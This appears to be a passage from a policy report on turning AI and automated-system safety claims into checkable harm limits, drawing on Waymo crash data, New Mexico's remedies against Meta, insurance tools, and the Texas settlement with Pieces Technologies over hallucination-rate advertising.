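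The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, there would still be a reduction of about 74%.

This is a far better harm measure than the ones Uber relied on before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, because it includes third parties and lists pedestrians and cyclists separately. But it only reports results. Waymo doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay below any particular figure. It could promise fewer than one injury crash per million miles, and anyone with the federal reports and Waymo's mileage could then check whether it had met that limit.

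The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has independently checked the comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that is 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, with 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

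### What critics dispute about Waymo's record

Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher, points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. That record looks worse than the American average of about one death every 80 million miles, but two crashes are compatible with any rate from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. By the rule of three, even a company with no deaths would need 240 million miles to show that it beats the national average. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, says in The New Republic's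 *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data.

Koopman also objects that the total mixes many versions of the software. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Resetting is feasible for serious injuries. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so a new version with none would need about 14 million miles to show that it does better. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles. The fleet therefore drove about 100 million miles in the next six months, and at that rate it would cover 14 million miles in roughly four weeks. Showing an improvement in deaths would take more than a year.

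Many of the cars are also empty, with nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found no passengers in 52.1% of driverless crashes across all operators. Someone was injured in 28.1% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 65.6% of similar human ones. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 43.8%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars affect how severe crashes are, not how often they happen, and they can't explain why Waymo injures fewer pedestrians. Waymo also points out that airbags go off even in empty cars, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82% too. Empty cars probably account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it.

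The choice of benchmark is harder to settle. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues that Waymo should compare itself with professional drivers, because robotaxis will replace them and they may be safer than average. The argument is reasonable, but the accompanying figures are unusable. An editor's note in Nessen (2026) says the researchers retracted their comparison with New York's for-hire drivers because of discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers.

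A final dispute is about the total amount of driving. If robotaxis are pleasant enough, people may take more trips, so Koopman would rather count deaths per person than per mile. Whether injuries rise depends on what the new miles replace, so Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it replies that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before crashes increased. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injuries rose. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, almost any robotaxi crash on that trip is an additional one.

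### Could the risk move to other people?

An 82% reduction in total could hide an increase for some group. None of the groups in Waymo's table is worse off, but the gains are uneven. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. Jang found that in rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless car rarely ran into the other vehicle. The remaining injuries therefore come disproportionately from human drivers hitting a robotaxi from behind.

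Other groups don't appear in the table. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports complaints that Waymo cars stop in bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. A San Francisco cyclist is suing over an injury from a passenger's door, and Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta have driven past school buses while children were getting off. The crash data should include a cyclist hit by a Waymo's door, but Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police records count vehicles. If a cyclist swerves around a Waymo in a bike lane and another car hits her, Waymo's total doesn't include the crash.

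The school bus problem wouldn't show up in the injury count until a car hit a child. A city that wants to catch such problems sooner could count illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, and bike-lane stops per 1,000 drop-offs.

### Who supplies the evidence?

Even this unusually open comparison depends on the company for mileage data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that crash reports can't establish comparative risk without it, and Waymo's competitors don't publish theirs. IIHS concludes that the present federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

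The other is the written account of each crash. Jang used a language model to identify from these accounts which vehicle hit the other. According to the recorded damage, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 26 of the crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame their reports. In 46% of the crashes where the operator had named a police agency in one box of the form, the account included nothing that would have led the model to treat the crash as reportable. Regulators who want independent evidence should therefore ask for measurements, such as the point of impact, rather than rely on a description.

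The video company's harms are harder to see from outside. A crash leaves a damaged car, a police report and perhaps an insurance claim, but a teenager who watches 50 self-harm videos leaves a record only on the company's servers. Outsiders have four ways to get evidence about her, or about the boy in the clip:

| Route | Who controls access | Self-harm limit | The boy in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
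| Survey | Whoever runs the survey | Too rare to measure this way | Yes, if schools survey every pupil |
| Data donation | Users who volunteer | Only with tens of thousands of donors | Only if a donor's records include the clip |
| Researcher access | A regulator or university, if the rules say so | Yes, if it includes viewing logs | Yes, if researchers can search for clips |
| Audit | The auditor, within the terms of the contract | Yes | Yes, if the contract covers people without accounts |

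In data donation, users share their own records, either by requesting a copy from the company or by installing software that collects them. Milli and colleagues used a browser extension when they compared tweets from 806 people. The company can't choose which users take part, but the volunteers may differ from everyone else. A study of that size is too small to rule out rare harms. If none of the 806 donors had a case, we could conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 269, by the rule of three.

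The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, under rules that took effect in October 2025. That month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

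These decisions help researchers who study what platforms show in public. They don't establish what a regulator will do when a platform refuses to hand over viewing logs, which an auditor needs to check a limit on self-harm recommendations. The video app is too small for these rules to apply, so its guarantee has to give the auditor the right to see the logs.

AI developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI have also agreed to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Like OpenAI's own tests, an outside evaluation of a chatbot measures its answers, not what happens to the people who read them.

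An independent audit can also measure the wrong thing. Critics say that nobody outside Waymo knows how many remote staff assist its cars or how much they contribute to its safety record. Waymo replied to Zipper that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had audited its remote assistance and found that it met industry standards. That finding is useful, but it doesn't answer either question. Before relying on an audit, a reader should find out whether the auditor compared the company's procedures with a standard or measured outcomes for the people affected.

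### Lessons in drafting from New Mexico

After a jury found that Meta had misled the public, New Mexico asked the First Judicial District Court to order changes to Meta's platforms and appoint someone to monitor them. Judge Biedscheid agreed that Meta's recommendations could trap teenagers in harmful "rabbit holes", but refused to order any change to the design of its algorithms.

One of the judge's reasons was the way the state's requests were drafted. The First Judicial District Court called them "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and compared granting them to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. Better drafting might not have been enough, because the judge also reasoned that changing how Meta displays content would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from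 liability for what their users post.

The judge's refusal to appoint a monitor is a clearer lesson in drafting. The judge wrote that a factory monitor usually measures pollution and reports whether it is within satisfactory levels. In that analogy, New Mexico's monitor would have chosen which pollutants to test for and what level of each was acceptable. In this report's terms, the state had named a checker before defining the protected quantity or the limit.

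The judge instead tried to write requirements that anyone could recognise as met or broken. If Meta breaks one, the state can return to court for further orders or penalties. It can also ask any agency to review Meta's compliance, and the court may still appoint a monitor for a term that causes repeated disputes. Several of the requirements are precise:

- Meta must limit each user under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.
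- It must send these users no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., apart from messages from people they're connected to and urgent alerts.
- A person must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.
- Meta must file a progress report with the court every six months for five years.

The 90-hour limit protects each teenager, and an auditor with the logs could check it for every account. But it limits exposure rather than harm, since a teenager could spend the allowed three hours a day watching self-harm videos.

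The requirement about images of child sexual abuse has a different weakness. Meta must report its detection rate for new images to the state and to the national centre that receives reports of such images, and the rate must rise by at least 5% by the end of the five years. The decree doesn't specify how to calculate the rate, or whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points. If Meta now detects 60% of new images, the target could be 63% or 65%. Calculating the share detected also requires an estimate of how many images Meta misses, and the decree doesn't specify how to make one.

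Even with those gaps filled, this requirement would measure Meta's performance and not what happens to children. Suppose users post 1,000 new images and Meta detects 60%, so it misses 400. If users post 2,000 five years later and Meta detects 63%, it meets its target but misses 740.

New Mexico could have proposed a direct measure of harm to children, such as the share of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 who receive unwanted sexual advances in a week. In Instagram's own 2021 survey, 13% reported this. The state could have asked the court to require a fall to 10%, which it could check without any data from Meta by surveying a random sample of pupils every year. By the formula for A/B tests, each survey would need about 1,800 young users to detect that change. The judge would then have had a specific harm and a limit on it. Meta could still have objected that other things affect the figure, so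 the state would have needed to compare it with the trend on other apps.

The decree's rule on researchers is better. Meta must keep its research tools available for studies of its platforms, and university oversight boards will decide who is qualified, which methods are ethical and what research has merit, so Meta can't turn away a researcher whose findings it might dislike. But the judge did not order Meta to add new data, and its main research library covers public posts, not the private messages where most unwanted advances happen.

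All this could take a long time. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five years don't run until the appeals are over.

### Who receives the money?

Even a precise guarantee with an independent checker doesn't help an injured person unless someone has the right to enforce it. The usual legal and financial tools differ mainly in whom they pay:

| Tool | Who can use it | Who usually receives the money | What triggers it |
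|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | The customer who signed it | The customer | The supplier misses an agreed figure |
| Performance insurance | The policyholder | The policyholder | The AI system performs below an insured level |
| Liability insurance | An injured person, through a claim against the deployer | The injured person | The deployer is legally responsible |
| Consumer protection law | Usually a public authority | The state, or sometimes customers | A company misleads people |

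Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a month for software that summarises patients' records. The supplier guarantees an error rate below 1 in 10,000 and a 10% refund if it misses that target. If the error rate goes over the limit, the hospital gets $10,000 back. A patient who received the wrong drug because of a bad summary gets nothing under the contract, since patients didn't sign it and usually can't enforce it. Performance insurance has the same gap. Whether the policy covers an error rate or a sales forecast, it repays the supplier or the hospital for its own financial loss.

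Liability insurance is closer to what affected people need, because it pays for injuries to others. The insurer also has a reason to check the deployer's claims, because it loses money if they are wrong. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites a comparison covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. An insurer can use such figures to charge a safer operator less. But the paper has to rely on the mileage that Waymo chooses to disclose.

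Like any scheme that relies on claims, though, liability cover misses people who don't know what harmed them or can't prove it. An insurer would see few claims from the video app's victims and might conclude that the app was safe.

### Texas and the hallucination rate

Authorities can challenge a safety claim under consumer protection law without proving that anyone was injured, as a Texas case from 2024 shows. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the software has made up. The two limits are equal.

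Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that the error rates Pieces Technologies advertised were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces settled without payment, denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it calculated it.

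Under the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support "fewer than 1 in 100,000" at 95% confidence. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough, but people who understand medical records would have had to read 300,000 of them. If the rate applies to each summary, the full set could contain 54 severe errors and still meet the claim.

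The settlement helps hospitals, which can now ask how the company arrived at its number. It didn't establish whether the number was wrong, and it gave patients neither money nor a right to learn whether a summary of their records contained an error.

Later federal cases have followed a similar pattern. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. This compensates the deployer, but the pupils, who bear the risk of a missed knife, get only the protection the school buys next. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although it was 53% accurate on general writing in tests.

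New Mexico's case against Meta shows that the penalties can be much larger when a company misleads the public about children's safety. But that money also goes to the state, and laws against misleading claims make it riskier to publish a harm rate than to publish nothing. A regulator can correct this by requiring every deployer of a certain kind of system to publish the rate, using a definition and sample size the regulator chooses.

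Without waiting for that, the video company can state in its terms that any teenager, and anyone under 18 who appears in a clip, has the right to enforce the guarantee, whether or not they have an account. It can also put the money for support and compensation in a fund controlled by an independent trustee, so that victims don't have to sue to be paid. If an insurer covers those payments, the premium should rise with the number of cases the auditor finds, because otherwise the company could break the guarantee every year at no extra cost.
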